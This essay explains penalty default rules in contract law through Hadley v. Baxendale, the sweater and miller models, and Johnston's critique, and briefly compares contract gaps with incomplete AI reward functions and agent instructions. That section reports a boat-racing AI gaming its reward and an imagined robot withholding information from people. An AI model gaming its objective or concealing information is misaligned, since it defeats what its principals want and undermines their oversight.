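# When Forcing Someone to Specify Fails: Strategic Silence and Unformed Preferences in Contracts and AI Instructions

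## What is an information-forcing rule, and what does it assume?

An information-forcing rule is a legal rule that puts a party to a contract at a disadvantage if it stays silent, so that it discloses something it knows or wants. The idea comes from the economic analysis of contract law, and its best-known statement is Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's 1989 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts". It is relevant to AI because people also leave things out of their instructions to AI systems, and somebody has to decide what the system does in those cases.

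### Gaps and what fills them

Every contract has gaps. Two firms might agree on a sale of steel, for example, and write nothing about a strike that closes the port. A contract without gaps, which economists call a "complete contingent contract," would settle the parties' rights and duties in every possible state of affairs, but nobody has ever written one. When a dispute falls in a gap, a court needs a rule for deciding it. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the field's general theories, points out that courts cannot avoid having one. Even refusing to enforce any incomplete contract would be a rule for gaps, because it would mean that the parties owe each other nothing.

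A default rule is a term that the law supplies when a contract doesn't address an issue, and the parties can agree to replace it. An immutable rule applies whatever they write. In American sales law, for example, a buyer and seller cannot waive the duty to act in good faith. Only defaults matter here, because an immutable rule gives the parties no reason to specify a different term.

Most defaults copy the term that most parties in that position would have chosen. Scholars call these "majoritarian" defaults, and Craswell gives two reasons for them, both based on the cost of drafting. Some contingencies are so unlikely that nobody will pay a lawyer to write a clause about them, so the default will stay in place and should be sensible. For others, the parties could afford to write a clause, but a default that matches what they would have written saves them the trouble. One term will not suit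 all parties, however. Courts can tailor the term to the parties before them, but that requires vaguer standards, which lead to more litigation and more mistakes.

A penalty default is a default term that at least one party does not want, chosen to make that party state a different one. It works when the parties replace it, unlike a majoritarian default, which works when they leave it alone.

### The missing price and the missing quantity

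The Uniform Commercial Code (U.C.C.), the model statute that nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, contains an example of each. Suppose a bakery orders 500 sacks of flour and the written order omits the price. If the parties meant to make a contract anyway, a court will supply a reasonable price as of the time of delivery. Now suppose the order gives a price of $20 a sack but omits the number of sacks. With some exceptions, the court will enforce the contract only up to the quantity shown in the writing, so if the writing shows none, it will enforce nothing rather than supply a reasonable number.

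The zero-quantity rule is a very poor guess at what the parties wanted, since nobody signs an order for zero sacks of flour. Ayres and Gertner explain it by asking whether the court or the parties can supply the missing term more cheaply. A court can find a price by looking at the flour market on the day of delivery. To find a quantity, it would have to reconstruct the bakery's customers, storage and plans, at some public expense. The rule pushes the parties to prevent that expense by writing down one number.

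A contract can state its quantity as a formula instead of a number. The Code lets a buyer promise to take all of its requirements from one seller. The beverage company Milo's Tea did this in a supply contract for bottles, which *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reproduces for an experiment. That promise is specific enough for a court to apply, even though neither side knew the final quantity when it signed.

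### The miller and the carrier

In the flour order, the bakery and the seller both knew how many sacks they had in mind. In the other standard example, one party knows something the other does not.

In May 1853 the crankshaft of a steam engine broke at the Gloucester flour mill of Joseph and Jonah Hadley, and the mill stopped. The engine's makers in Greenwich needed the old shaft as a pattern for a new one. The Hadleys sent a servant to the carriers Pickford & Co., where the clerk said that a shaft handed in before noon would reach Greenwich the next day. The Hadleys paid £2 4s. for the carriage. *How a Gloucester Flour Mill Made Legal History* (Conway-Jones, 2016), a local historian's account, describes the rest of the journey. The shaft reached London by rail the following morning, but Pickford's London staff did not know of the clerk's promise. They kept it until the Friday, sent it on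 by water with other goods for the same firm, and then had to wait for the tide to land it. It arrived five working days late. Pickford's offered £25, the Hadleys wanted about £125 for lost profits, and a jury gave them £50.

In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), the Court of Exchequer overturned that verdict and set the rule that common-law courts still use. A party that breaks a contract owes the other side for losses that arise naturally from the breach and for losses that both parties could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. If the sender has told the carrier of special circumstances, the carrier is liable for the loss that those circumstances make likely. If the carrier did not know of them, it owes only the loss that would follow in most cases. Baron Alderson, who gave the judgment, thought that most millers who send off a broken shaft would lose no profits if it arrived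 late, because they might have a spare or the mill might be out of action for some other reason. The court therefore held that the jury should not have considered lost profits, and it ordered a new trial. Conway-Jones found no record of a new trial and assumes that the parties settled.

Why do theorists read this as an information-forcing rule? Take a miller with no spare shaft. He stands to lose a great deal from a delay, he knows it, and the carrier does not. Under the limit to foreseeable loss he recovers none of his lost profits unless he speaks up beforehand. Once he has, the carrier can send the shaft by wagon instead of by barge, or charge more for the risk, or turn the job down. Alderson came close to this reasoning himself when he wrote that parties who knew of the special circumstances might have made special terms about damages, and that it would be unjust to deprive them of that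 advantage. (Ayres and Gertner later turned the case into a formal model, which the next section works through.)

The same rule does not penalize a miller who does have a spare, because it gives him roughly the cover he would have chosen. Craswell makes the general point that the default determines which customers have a reason to ask for something different. If the default damages are low, customers with much at stake will try to negotiate them upward, and if they are high, customers with little at stake will offer to accept less in return for a lower price. Either way, the seller can infer something from who asks and who stays quiet.

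According to the printed report of the case, the Hadleys' servant told the clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must be sent immediately. Yet the Court of Exchequer treated the special circumstances as never communicated, and did not explain the discrepancy. If the report is right, the Hadleys did disclose their situation to a clerk but gained nothing by it. A disclosure has to reach whoever acts on it, in a form that person will count as having been told.

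### Who is the information for?

The zero-quantity rule pushes the parties to state information for a court's benefit. They already share that information and usually have little reason to hide it from each other, so the rule mainly saves the court time. The rule in *Hadley* pushes one party to inform the other. That disclosure can change the bargain, because a carrier who learns that a whole mill depends on one shaft may charge more. The customer therefore has a motive to keep quiet, and much of the later dispute is about how strong that motive is.

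Craswell adds a case in which the missing information is about the law itself. Suppose the default damages for breach are small, the seller knows this, and the buyer believes they are large. The buyer will buy too little insurance and take too few precautions. If the law switches to a large default, a seller who wants smaller damages has to write a clause that lowers them, and a buyer who reads the clause learns what he could recover.

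These rules have drawbacks. The parties have to negotiate and draft a replacement term, and if they forget, they are stuck with a term that lawmakers chose because it suited them badly. Lawmakers may also misjudge which side is better informed and so penalize the wrong one. Craswell notes that the recipient sometimes has no use for the information disclosed, as with a mass seller that cannot practicably adjust its prices or its care for individual buyers.

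### From contracts to instructions

The comparison between contracts and AI comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics. The paper is about reward functions, which score numerically how good each of an AI system's actions is in each situation. A designer writes a reward function to express what people want, but it falls short in much the way contracts do. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

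Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give parallel reasons why contracts and AI designs fall short. Designers and contracting parties both fail to think of every contingency and economize on effort. Some contract terms cannot be enforced because no court could verify them, and some goals cannot be programmed because nobody yet knows how to teach them. Either side may also leave a matter open on purpose and plan to revise it later. On this view, misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and better drafting would not eliminate it.

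Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room and then finds a vase in its path. If the reward covers only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes walks around it, because law and custom add an implied term to her contract about not breaking things. They conjecture that AI systems will need a way to consult the same outside norms. They hope for a system that fills gaps well, as a good court would, which is closer to the reasonable-price default than to the zero-quantity default, and they spend little time on how to make the human say more.

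*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) extends the comparison to AI systems that act on instructions in ordinary language. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what the agent may sell, to whom, or by what methods. The user is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. Kolt draws on the American law of agency, which requires a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask for clarification.

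A system that receives an incomplete instruction can do one of three things. Suppose a user asks it to book a hotel in Lyon for a conference but doesn't mention a budget.

- It can guess, and book a mid-priced room near the venue. This is the reasonable-price approach.
- It can ask about the budget but carry on with a guess if no answer comes.
- It can refuse to book anything until the principal names a figure. Call this a clarification demand. It resembles the zero-quantity rule, because silence gets the principal nothing.

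The case for guessing has recently become stronger. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and had readers choose among four possible answers about what it provided. Lay readers were right about half the time and practicing lawyers 59% of the time. Large language models, with only the rest of the contract to go on, were right 88% of the time, but their accuracy fell to around 60% where the parties had chosen something idiosyncratic. This resembles *Hadley* in that guessing works in the usual course and does worse in special circumstances, where forcing a statement would be most useful. Arbel and Hoffman caution that their test fits best where the parties had agreed on a term without writing it down, or would have agreed had they thought about it. It reveals little about terms on which they disagreed, or which they did not want a court to fill.

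Current agents seem inclined to guess even about what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents on tasks with missing information, found that when users left constraints unclear, agents seldom asked for clarification and then complied with those constraints less well. It advises users to put boundaries first, for example by separating permission to inspect a report from permission to open the underlying records.

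The parallel with contract law is loose in several ways. No court or other authority supplies the missing term afterwards. The system fills it in and acts, and the principal finds out from the result. The miller's silence may have kept his freight charge down, but someone who tells an assistant more about a trip normally pays the same for the assistant. The two sides also often have no opposed interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designers do not bargain with machines over the reward and that the two share a goal in principle, so the strategic explanations for gaps carry over less obviously than the others. They do think a conflict can arise once a system is running on a reward that differs from what people want, but they then imagine the robot withholding information, not the person.

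The two also differ in timing, which makes the clarification demand harsher. A bakery that forgets to write down the number of sacks will usually get its flour anyway, because the zero-quantity rule matters only if the deal ends up in court. A clarification demand always stops the work at once. Kolt notes that even ordinary requests for clarification burden the principal and can undermine the value of delegating.

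### Four assumptions

A penalty for silence produces the information only if four things are true of the party that bears it.

1. **It has the information.** The Hadleys knew that their mill was idle for want of a shaft. But Arbel and Hoffman, sorting the reasons for contractual silence, include the parties who never thought about the contingency at all, and a penalty cannot extract from them a view they do not hold. The traveler to Lyon may never have considered what a room is worth.
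2. **It gains by disclosing it.** The miller gains cover for his profits, but he may also face a higher freight charge, and if the charge rises by more than the cover is worth to him he will keep quiet. Jason Johnston built his 1990 objection to penalty defaults on this possibility.
3. **It is free to disclose it.** A miller may talk about his own mill as he likes. A lawyer who gives an AI system a task may hold the missing fact in confidence for a client.
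4. **It can state it for less than silence costs.** Writing "500 sacks" takes a moment. Explaining what would make a report persuasive to a particular board may take longer than writing the report, and a principal in that position will do the job alone, or type whatever gets past the question.

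## Why would a party hide information that would enlarge the joint gain?

Before 1989, economic writers mostly explained gaps in contracts by the cost of filling them. On this account, gaps are not a problem, because sensible parties leave out only clauses that would cost more than they are worth.

Ayres and Gertner accepted that drafting costs leave gaps in contracts but added a second cause, strategic incompleteness, in which a party leaves a gap because she gains by withholding information. (Contingencies that nobody foresaw raise a different problem, which they mention in a footnote.) The two causes call for different defaults. A majoritarian default is enough when drafting costs cause the gap, but it may reward a party who stays silent on purpose, because she gets the term she wants without revealing that she wants it. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone describes economic accounts of contract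 as still making room for both kinds of default.

### The size of the pie and the share of it

The two sides of a deal have to divide the total gain it produces, which Ayres and Gertner call the size of the pie. Disclosing a fact can increase that total and still leave the person who disclosed it with less than they would have gotten by staying silent.

They illustrate the distinction in a footnote about a sweater. The seller values it at $50 and the buyer at $150, so a sale creates a gain of $100, and the price only determines how they split it. Now suppose the seller could also agree to alter the sleeves, which would cost $10 and make the sweater worth $50 more to the buyer. The total gain would grow by $40, to $140. But if only the buyer knows what the alteration is worth to him, it won't happen unless he asks.

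Whether the buyer asks about the sleeves depends on how asking would affect the price. Suppose the seller takes him for a casual shopper and is about to sell the sweater for $75, which would give the buyer $75 of the gain and the seller $25. If the buyer asks about the sleeves, the seller realizes how much he wants this particular sweater and holds out for half of the larger gain, which means a price of $130. The sweater is worth $200 to the buyer with the sleeves he wants, so he gains $70. Asking has increased the joint gain by $40 but reduced his own gain by $5, so he would have done better to keep quiet. If the price had risen by less than $50, he would have come out ahead by asking.

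Drafting costs play no part in this. One sentence would settle the matter of the sleeves, and the buyer leaves it out anyway.

Ayres and Gertner also give the examples of a car buyer and an injured athlete. A buyer who explains what she needs helps the dealer find a car that suits her, but she also lets the dealer work out how much she would pay for it. The athlete may know of an injury that the team doesn't know about. A clause about what happens if he cannot play might suit both sides, but proposing one would give the team a reason to examine him more closely and offer a lower salary. So he doesn't propose it, and the contract doesn't cover injuries.

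The car buyer hides how much the deal is worth to her, while the athlete hides how much it may cost the other side. Whether a penalty default works depends heavily on this difference.

The athlete's problem also affects people who have nothing to hide. A healthy player may want an injury clause too, but if he asks for one, the team might mistakenly conclude that he has a health problem. If healthy players stay silent for this reason, every player signs the same contract and the team can't tell them apart. Economists call this pooling. The opposite is separating, where different types of people choose different terms and so reveal their types.

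*Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (Spier, 1992) proves a version of this idea in a model where leaving out a clause can signal a party's type, as when a player shows confidence in his knee by not asking for an injury clause. If clauses cost something to draft or enforce, private information leads to more gaps than there would be if both sides knew everything. The result depends on that cost, because if clauses were free, a confident player would usually still take a little insurance against injury, and private information would shrink the clause without removing it. Private information and drafting costs can therefore work together to create gaps, and a small drafting cost may be enough to make a reluctant party say nothing.

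### Two types of miller

Ayres and Gertner tested their account on *Hadley v. Baxendale*, the case of the broken mill shaft, with a model of the whole market for transporting goods. In *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*, Bebchuk and Shavell (1991) built a similar model to compare how the *Hadley* rule and unlimited liability affect what buyers tell sellers and how much care sellers take.

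The millers in Ayres and Gertner's model come in two types. A low-damage miller loses little if his shaft arrives late, perhaps because he has a spare, and a high-damage miller loses a lot. Each miller knows his own type, but the carriers know only how common each type is. A carrier can spend more on precaution to make delay less likely, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the miller's type. Because the carriers compete, they charge what they expect carriage to cost them, including any damages. A miller who wants something other than the default must pay the cost of negotiating for it.

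The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the article. Carriage costs 10. A late shaft costs a low-damage miller 100 and a high-damage miller 1,000. If the carrier spends 2 on precaution, the risk of delay is 10%, and if it spends 30, the risk falls to 2%. Five percent of millers are high-damage.

If carriers could see each miller's type and were liable for his whole loss, they would take only basic precaution for a low-damage miller. The carrier would spend 12 on carriage and basic precaution and expect to pay 10 in damages, so the price would be 22. Extra precaution would cost 28 more and reduce expected damages by only 8. For a high-damage miller, the same 28 would reduce expected damages by 80, so the carrier would take the extra precaution. The price would then be 60, made up of 10 for carriage, 30 for precaution and 20 for expected damages.

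The default rule matters because carriers cannot actually see a miller's type. The table gives each miller's total expected cost, the price plus any uncompensated loss.

| | Low-damage miller | High-damage miller |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier knows his type and is fully liable | 22 | 60 |
| Limited liability, miller says nothing | 22 | 112 |
| Full liability, miller says nothing | 26.50 | 26.50 |

### Under limited liability

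The first case is a limited default, under which a carrier that has been told nothing special owes at most 100 for a delay. It charges every silent miller 22 and takes basic precaution. The low-damage miller is content because he would have bought exactly this. The high-damage miller also pays 22, but he has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and recovering only 100. This adds an expected loss of 90, which brings his expected cost to 112. If he tells the carrier about his mill and negotiates full cover, he pays 60, which saves him 52 before the cost of negotiating.

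Ayres and Gertner express this as a condition. A high-damage miller contracts around the default if f_H, the inefficiency that results when a carrier treats his shaft like any other, is greater than c_H, what it costs him to contract around it. Here f_H is 52, so he will speak up if doing so costs him 10 but not if it costs him 60. In the second case, he stays silent because of drafting costs rather than for any strategic reason, and his silence does no harm because disclosure would have cost more than it saved.

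The carrier can also believe a miller who says he has a lot at stake. A low-damage miller who falsely said so would pay 60 for a service he could have bought for 22, so he has no reason to exaggerate. As long as c_H is below 52, the two types separate. The carrier learns which five millers need special care and can infer from the silence of the other ninety-five that they do not.

### Under full liability

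Now suppose the default makes the carrier liable for the miller's entire loss, even if it had no warning. Millers like Hadley then have no reason to tell the carrier how much they could lose, although the rule seems kinder to them.

The carrier must quote everyone one price. An average late shaft now costs it 145 in damages (95% of 100 plus 5% of 1,000), and 10% of that is 14.50. Adding 12 for carriage and basic precaution gives a pooled price of 26.50. Taking more precaution with every shaft would raise the cost to 42.90, so no carrier offers it, and the five shafts that needed it get only basic precaution.

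A high-damage miller now gets full cover for 26.50. If he told the carrier that his damages are high, he would pay 60. Candor would cost him 33.50, so he would keep quiet even if negotiating were free. Economists call this gain an informational rent, meaning what a party keeps because the other side does not know how much the deal is worth to that party.

The low-damage millers pay for what the high-damage millers save. In every hundred millers, the 95 low-damage ones each pay 4.50 too much, or 427.50 in all, while the five high-damage ones each save 33.50, or 167.50 in all. The difference of 260 is lost, because the five high-damage shafts were shipped with too little care, wasting 52 on each. The high-damage millers get a larger share of a smaller joint gain.

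Any low-damage miller could end this by offering to accept a cap of 100 on damages in return for the lower price of 22. A high-damage miller would not make the same offer, because the cap would raise his expected cost back to 112. But a low-damage miller saves only 4.50 by making the offer, so he will accept the pooled price if negotiating costs him 5. If it costs 4, he and all the other low-damage millers will take the cap instead. The carriers will then know that anyone still asking for full cover is a high-damage miller, and will charge him 60 and take proper care of his shaft.

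Both defaults can produce separation, but they differ in who has to speak. Suppose negotiating costs 10. Under limited liability, the five high-damage millers negotiate, at a total cost of 50. Under full liability, nobody negotiates and 260 is wasted, so limited liability, the penalty default, is clearly better here.

However, this depends on high-damage millers being rare. Suppose eighty in every hundred millers were high-damage. Limited liability would force all eighty to negotiate, at a total cost of 800. Under full liability, the pooled price would be so high that the twenty low-damage millers would opt out, at a total cost of 200, which would also reveal who the high-damage millers were. The rule in *Hadley* would then be the more expensive way to get the same information. The economic case for the rule therefore depends on Baron Alderson having been roughly right about what most millers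 stand to lose, and neither the model nor his judgment provides evidence on this.

### Why competition matters

With these numbers, the penalty default prevents strategic silence. A miller with high damages gains 33.50 by hiding them under full liability but loses 52 by hiding them under limited liability. The default works only because of the model's assumptions about carriers.

When a high-damage miller speaks up, he reveals that he would pay far more than 60 to have his shaft carried carefully, since the alternative costs him 112. Each carrier would like to charge him 100, but if one tries, a competitor will offer 90, and so on down to 60. The price rises from 22 to 60 only because his shaft costs more to carry and insure, so he keeps all of the 52 that his disclosure saves.

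The sweater buyer had no such protection. He faced one seller, who raised the price on learning how much he wanted the sweater, although the extra work cost only $10. The competitive model assumes that sellers can't do this, so it leaves out this motive for hiding information. The miller who hides under full liability is more like the injured athlete, because he conceals a cost that he imposes on the other side. A penalty default deals with that kind of silence by making him bear the cost unless he discloses it. It doesn't obviously help with the silence of the car buyer, who fears that the seller will charge her whatever she is willing to pay. A miller dealing with a carrier that has no rivals has the same fear, and Jason Johnston's objection starts from there.

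### Dealers who would rather not reveal their markup

Ayres and Gertner themselves saw that a party might prefer the penalty to disclosing information. They raised this when discussing a proposal by Victor Goldberg, a professor of contract law, for what a customer should owe a shop after cancelling an order.

*An economic analysis of the lost-volume retail seller* (1982) describes the standard case, *Neri v. Retail Marine Corp.* Neri agreed to buy a boat for $12,500 and backed out six days later. The dealer sold the boat to someone else four months later at the same price, but argued that it could have obtained another boat for the second customer and made two profits instead of one. New York's highest court agreed and awarded the dealer its lost profit of $2,500. Lawyers call a dealer in this position a lost-volume seller.

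Goldberg thinks the law should not award the lost profit. According to *The lost-volume seller puzzle* (1982), the dealer does lose roughly its gross margin, but full compensation would probably be inefficient, and the law should instead encourage the parties to agree on a nonrefundable deposit. *The Lost Volume Seller, R.I.P* (Goldberg 2018) restates the argument in terms of options. A buyer who may cancel has in effect bought an option, and the damages are its price. Under the present rule, a customer who cancels an order for a $20,000 car may owe $2,000 if the dealer can get plenty more of them, but nothing if the model is scarce and the dealer could not have made a second sale. Goldberg calls this perverse because dealers insist on deposits precisely when cars are scarce.

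His proposal would work as a penalty default. A dealer that wrote nothing about cancellation would collect nothing, so it would have to name its terms. Ayres and Gertner worried that some retailers would accept zero damages anyway. If the boat dealer writes a clause entitling it to its lost profit of $2,500, every customer who reads the contract learns that a fifth of the price is margin and asks for a discount. Suppose one customer in twenty cancels. The clause is then worth an average of $125 per sale, so the dealer loses money by including it if the average discount is $200. The dealer therefore stays silent and accepts zero damages.

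A larger markup makes this worse. Goldberg describes a dispute between two businesses over goods priced at about $98,000. The seller's variable costs were only about $22,000, and the court awarded the $76,000 difference. A seller that had to claim that sum in advance would have revealed to its customer that more than three quarters of the price was margin.

But a seller can protect itself without disclosing its margin by asking for a deposit of some other size. In another of Goldberg's cases, the buyer of an airplane paid a nonrefundable $250,000 deposit, backed out, and demanded the money back as an unreasonable penalty. The seller showed only then that it had lost $1.8 million in profits, about seven times as much. The buyer could not have worked out that figure from the deposit. Because a retailer can escape the zero default with a round number that reveals very little, Ayres and Gertner's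 fear looks somewhat overstated. For the same reason, the default would not make sellers reveal much about their margins. Goldberg would not mind, since he wants a price for cancelling, and a deposit supplies one.

Adler and Schwartz (2006), in *Price Discrimination with Contract Terms*, reach a similar rule from a different starting point. Most American courts let a lost-volume seller recover its lost profits when they exceed the down payment, while a minority let it recover nothing. Adler and Schwartz would let the seller keep only the down payment, because they see such contracts as price discrimination and think the law should enforce them. In price discrimination, a seller charges customers different amounts for the same goods in the same quantity. Under their rule, the seller must state in the contract what a cancellation is worth, but it never has to explain how it arrived at that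 number.

### Information that someone paid for

Ayres and Gertner's second caution is that a party forced to share what it knows may stop gathering information. The discussion so far has assumed that the party already has the information. The miller learned that his mill had stopped without doing any research, so a rule that makes him mention it cannot discourage him from learning it.

Other information costs money to acquire. A mining company, for example, might survey farmland before making offers for it. Each survey costs $50,000, and one in ten finds ore that makes the land worth $1 million more. The average survey therefore produces $100,000 of value, twice its cost. But the company has to recover the cost of ten surveys, or $500,000, from each find. If the law gives it a strong enough reason to tell the farmer about the ore, and he then bargains for more than half of the extra million,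 the surveys lose money. The company then stops surveying, so nobody finds the ore and the farmer gains nothing.

As in the sweater example, what enlarges the joint gain can differ from what enlarges one party's share, but here the conflict arises at an earlier stage. A court looking at a single sale would see that the buyer concealed a valuable fact and would be tempted to penalize the silence, but it would not see the surveys that future buyers would decide not to make as a result. Penalty defaults are therefore safest for facts that a party learns in the course of its own affairs, such as how much flour it needs or whether it has a spare shaft.

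## Why might a penalty for silence still leave the informed party silent?

In the competitive model, rivalry between carriers makes it safe for a shipper to admit how much a delay would cost her. Johnston, in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990), objected that nobody in such a market really bargains. Each carrier wants to know the shipper's stakes only so that it can take the right amount of care. In ordinary bargaining, the seller also uses that knowledge to set the price, so the buyer tries to seem less eager. The case for a limited-liability default depends on the shipper announcing that delivery matters greatly to her, but doing so just before the carrier names its price is against her own interest.

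Johnston concluded that it is usually easier to bargain around a default of broad liability than around a penalty default. He drew this from several small models rather than a general theory, because he believed game theory had not yet solved bargaining in which both sides have secrets and each side's secret affects what the other stands to gain.

### One carrier, one offer

In Johnston's simplest model, a carrier makes a shipper a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The shipper's "value" is what she gains if her goods arrive, and therefore what she loses if they don't. She knows this value, but the carrier knows only the range it might fall in. Both know the chance of breach. Carriage costs the carrier nothing, and both sides care only about average outcomes. Drafting a different term also costs nothing, so drafting costs cannot explain any silence in the model.

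Suppose shippers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the carrier fails to deliver 10% of the time, and the default makes it liable for nothing. A shipper with value v will then pay up to 0.9v. If the carrier charges p, shippers whose value is at least p/0.9 accept, so it earns p × (1 − p/90) on average from each shipper it quotes. This is highest at a price of 45, which half the shippers accept.

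For a shipper whose value is 90, the shipment is worth 81 on average, so she keeps 36 after paying 45. This is her informational rent, and she gets it only because the carrier cannot tell her apart from a shipper who would barely pay 45.

If she convinces the carrier that her value is 90 and asks for cover, it will offer her full cover at a price of 90. She will then receive 90 whether or not the goods arrive, but she will have paid 90, so she gains nothing. The carrier's profit rises from 45 to 81, which is the price of 90 less 9 in expected damages. Disclosure moves 36 from her to the carrier, so she would rather say nothing and risk an uncompensated loss.

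Johnston's own limited default is a little more generous to shippers than zero liability because it lets them recover damages up to the average value, which is 50 here. The table compares the outcomes when nobody discloses.

| Default | Price | Who ships | What the shipper with value 90 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 45 | Values of 50 and over | 36 |
| Liability up to 50 | 50 | Values of 50 and over | 36 |
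| Full liability | 52.63 | Values of 52.63 and over | 37.37 |

The cap raises the price by exactly what the cover is worth to the informed party, so she has the same reason to stay silent as before. Johnston's formula gives the full-liability price as the highest possible value divided by (2 − q), where q is the chance of breach.

Johnston assumes that the carrier makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gives the carrier a lot of power, and defends the assumption in an appendix. The carrier may do better to name one high price and keep it than to start high and lower the price slowly, hoping that eager shippers accept early. If shippers lose little by waiting, those with the most at stake will wait for a low price and then hold the carrier to high damages.

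### Asking for more cover without naming a figure

The shipper could ask for full cover without stating her value and offer to pay 8 more for it. But the carrier will consider who would make that offer. Full cover is worth a tenth of a shipper's value to her, so only shippers with values above 80 would pay 8 for it. Covering any of them costs the carrier more than 8, so it would lose money on every one.

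Changing the price doesn't help, because cover always costs the carrier what it is worth to the shipper. The more expensive contract wouldn't bring in new customers either, because anyone willing to pay 53 for full cover already ships at 45 without it. Johnston concludes that, for some distributions of shippers' values, no increase in liability suits both sides.

However, the silence in this version of the model does no harm. The carrier takes the same care of every shipment, and neither side minds risk, so moving the loss from one to the other creates no gain. The shipment with a value of 90 produces a joint gain of 81 whether or not its owner discloses that value. The waste comes from shippers with values below 50, who don't ship at all although carrying their goods would cost nothing, and disclosure by the shipper with value 90 would not change that. The simple model therefore shows why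 a penalty might fail to draw out information, but not why that failure would matter. Johnston acknowledges that his assumptions exclude any gain from better precautions, and he relaxes them later.

### Bargaining down is easier

Suppose instead that the default is full liability and the carrier charges 52.63. A shipper with value 51 will not ship at that price, so she might ask for a cheaper contract with less cover and threaten to leave otherwise. The carrier can't check whether she is telling the truth, but it has a reason to consider her request because some shippers who make this threat would leave.

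If the carrier adds a no-liability contract priced at 45, it gains the shippers with values between 50 and 52.63. It also loses money on existing customers with values up to about 76, who would have paid the full price but switch to the cheaper contract. For every hundred shippers, it gains about 118 from the newcomers and loses about 28 on those who switch.

The same threat doesn't work in the other direction. According to Johnston, a shipper who says she will walk away unless she gets more cover at a higher price must be bluffing, because anyone who would accept the more expensive contract would also accept the default.

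This matters more when carriers fail more often. In the example above, the carrier's profit rises by only about 4%, from 2,132 to 2,222 per hundred shippers. In Johnston's own example, the carrier fails half the time. The full-liability price is then 66.67, and adding a contract that covers losses up to 50 at a price of 50 raises profit from 833 to 1,181. Few carriers fail that often, so the incentive to bargain down may be small in most markets.

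Broad liability also gives the shipper with value 90 no reason to speak. She already has full cover, and she keeps 37.37 by saying nothing. The shippers who speak up have little at stake. Once they have left for the cheaper contract, the carrier can infer that everyone who remains has a value above 76, and it may raise their price. But it still doesn't know which of them has most to lose, or why. Broad liability therefore makes bargaining more likely, but it compensates the best-informed party instead of making her disclose anything.

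### When disclosure would improve the service

The usual argument for the *Hadley* rule is that a carrier that knows what is at stake can take better care, so Johnston lets precautions vary. Suppose, for illustration, that spending 3 more on a shipment reduces the chance of breach from 10% to 2%. For a shipment worth 90, this prevents an expected loss of 7.20, so the joint gain rises by 4.20, from 81 to 85.20. If the shipper's silence keeps the carrier from taking this precaution, the parties lose that 4.20.

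If the shipper tells the carrier that her value is 90, she is no better off than before, because the carrier will take the whole 85.20 and she will lose her 36. She is in the same position as the sweater buyer who wanted the sleeves altered.

But she may not have to tell the carrier anything. Suppose the carrier publishes two prices, 45 for the basic service and 52 for extra care with full cover. If she chooses the better service, she keeps 38 instead of 36, and the carrier earns 47.20 from her instead of 45. Every shipper with a value above 70 will make the same choice, and the carrier gains on each of them. It learns only that her value is above 70, which is enough for it to take the right precautions. This works because the carrier commits to its prices before it hears from her. She would risk her informational rent if she revealed her precise value before the carrier had set a price.

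Johnston accepts that variable precautions allow a price that suits both sides, but he sees a further obstacle, which is that the shipper doesn't know how often the carrier fails. If a shipper with value 90 believes the chance of breach is 10%, she will pay up to 9 more for full cover. If she believes it is 1%, she will pay only 0.90 more. To sell her the cover, the carrier would have to persuade her that it is unreliable. But if the carrier has no liability, a shipper with value 50 who believes the chance of breach is 20% expects only 40 from shipping, so she will refuse to pay even the basic price of 45. A carrier that admits it is unreliable may therefore sell more cover to the customers it keeps but lose others altogether.

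If the carrier insists that it is very reliable, the shipper will wonder why she should pay for cover, and may suspect that the offer is just a way to charge her more. Under full liability, the carrier doesn't have this problem, because a reputation for reliability wins it business and also makes low-value shippers more willing to accept less cover. Johnston claims only that a shipper who underestimates the risk may turn down a contract that would have been good for both sides.

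### Careful and careless carriers

Competition helps less when shippers can't see which carriers are reliable. Johnston imagines a careful carrier and a careless one, which shippers can tell apart only by price. For example, the careful carrier might spend 5 on precautions and fail 2% of the time, while the careless one spends nothing and fails 10% of the time. Some shippers would lose 20 from a breach and others 200.

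If the default limits liability to 20, each shipment costs the careful carrier 5.40 and the careless carrier 2. A shipper with 200 at stake bears the loss above 20 herself, which costs her an average of 18 with the careless carrier and 3.60 with the careful one. She will therefore pay up to 14.40 more for the careful carrier, although its costs are only 3.40 higher. The careful carrier can therefore charge a high price, which she will take as a sign of quality. She doesn't need to negotiate for more cover, and a carrier that admitted how often it fails in order to sell her more would lose her to its competitor.

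Under full liability, the careful carrier can become cheaper than the careless one. If three in ten shippers have 200 at stake, the average loss is 74, and total costs per shipment are 6.48 for the careful carrier and 7.40 for the careless one. The careless carrier then has a reason to offer a cheap contract with limited liability, which suits shippers with little to lose. Offering that contract also reveals that the carrier is careless.

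Johnston treats this as further support for broad liability, because somebody bargains around that default. He calls the argument a sketch and does not prove it formally. But under limited liability, the valuable cargo still goes to the careful carrier, and its owner reveals that she has a lot at stake by paying more, without saying so. Efficiency depends on whether the right carrier gets the goods, and in this example a penalty default achieves that even though nobody replaces it.

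### A choice of contracts

A carrier with market power may offer a menu of contracts, with more cover at higher prices, and each shipper reveals something about herself by choosing one. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the carrier designs the menu for its own profit. To stop high-value shippers from taking the cheap contract, it makes that contract worse and leaves them some gain on the expensive one. This gain is again an informational rent.

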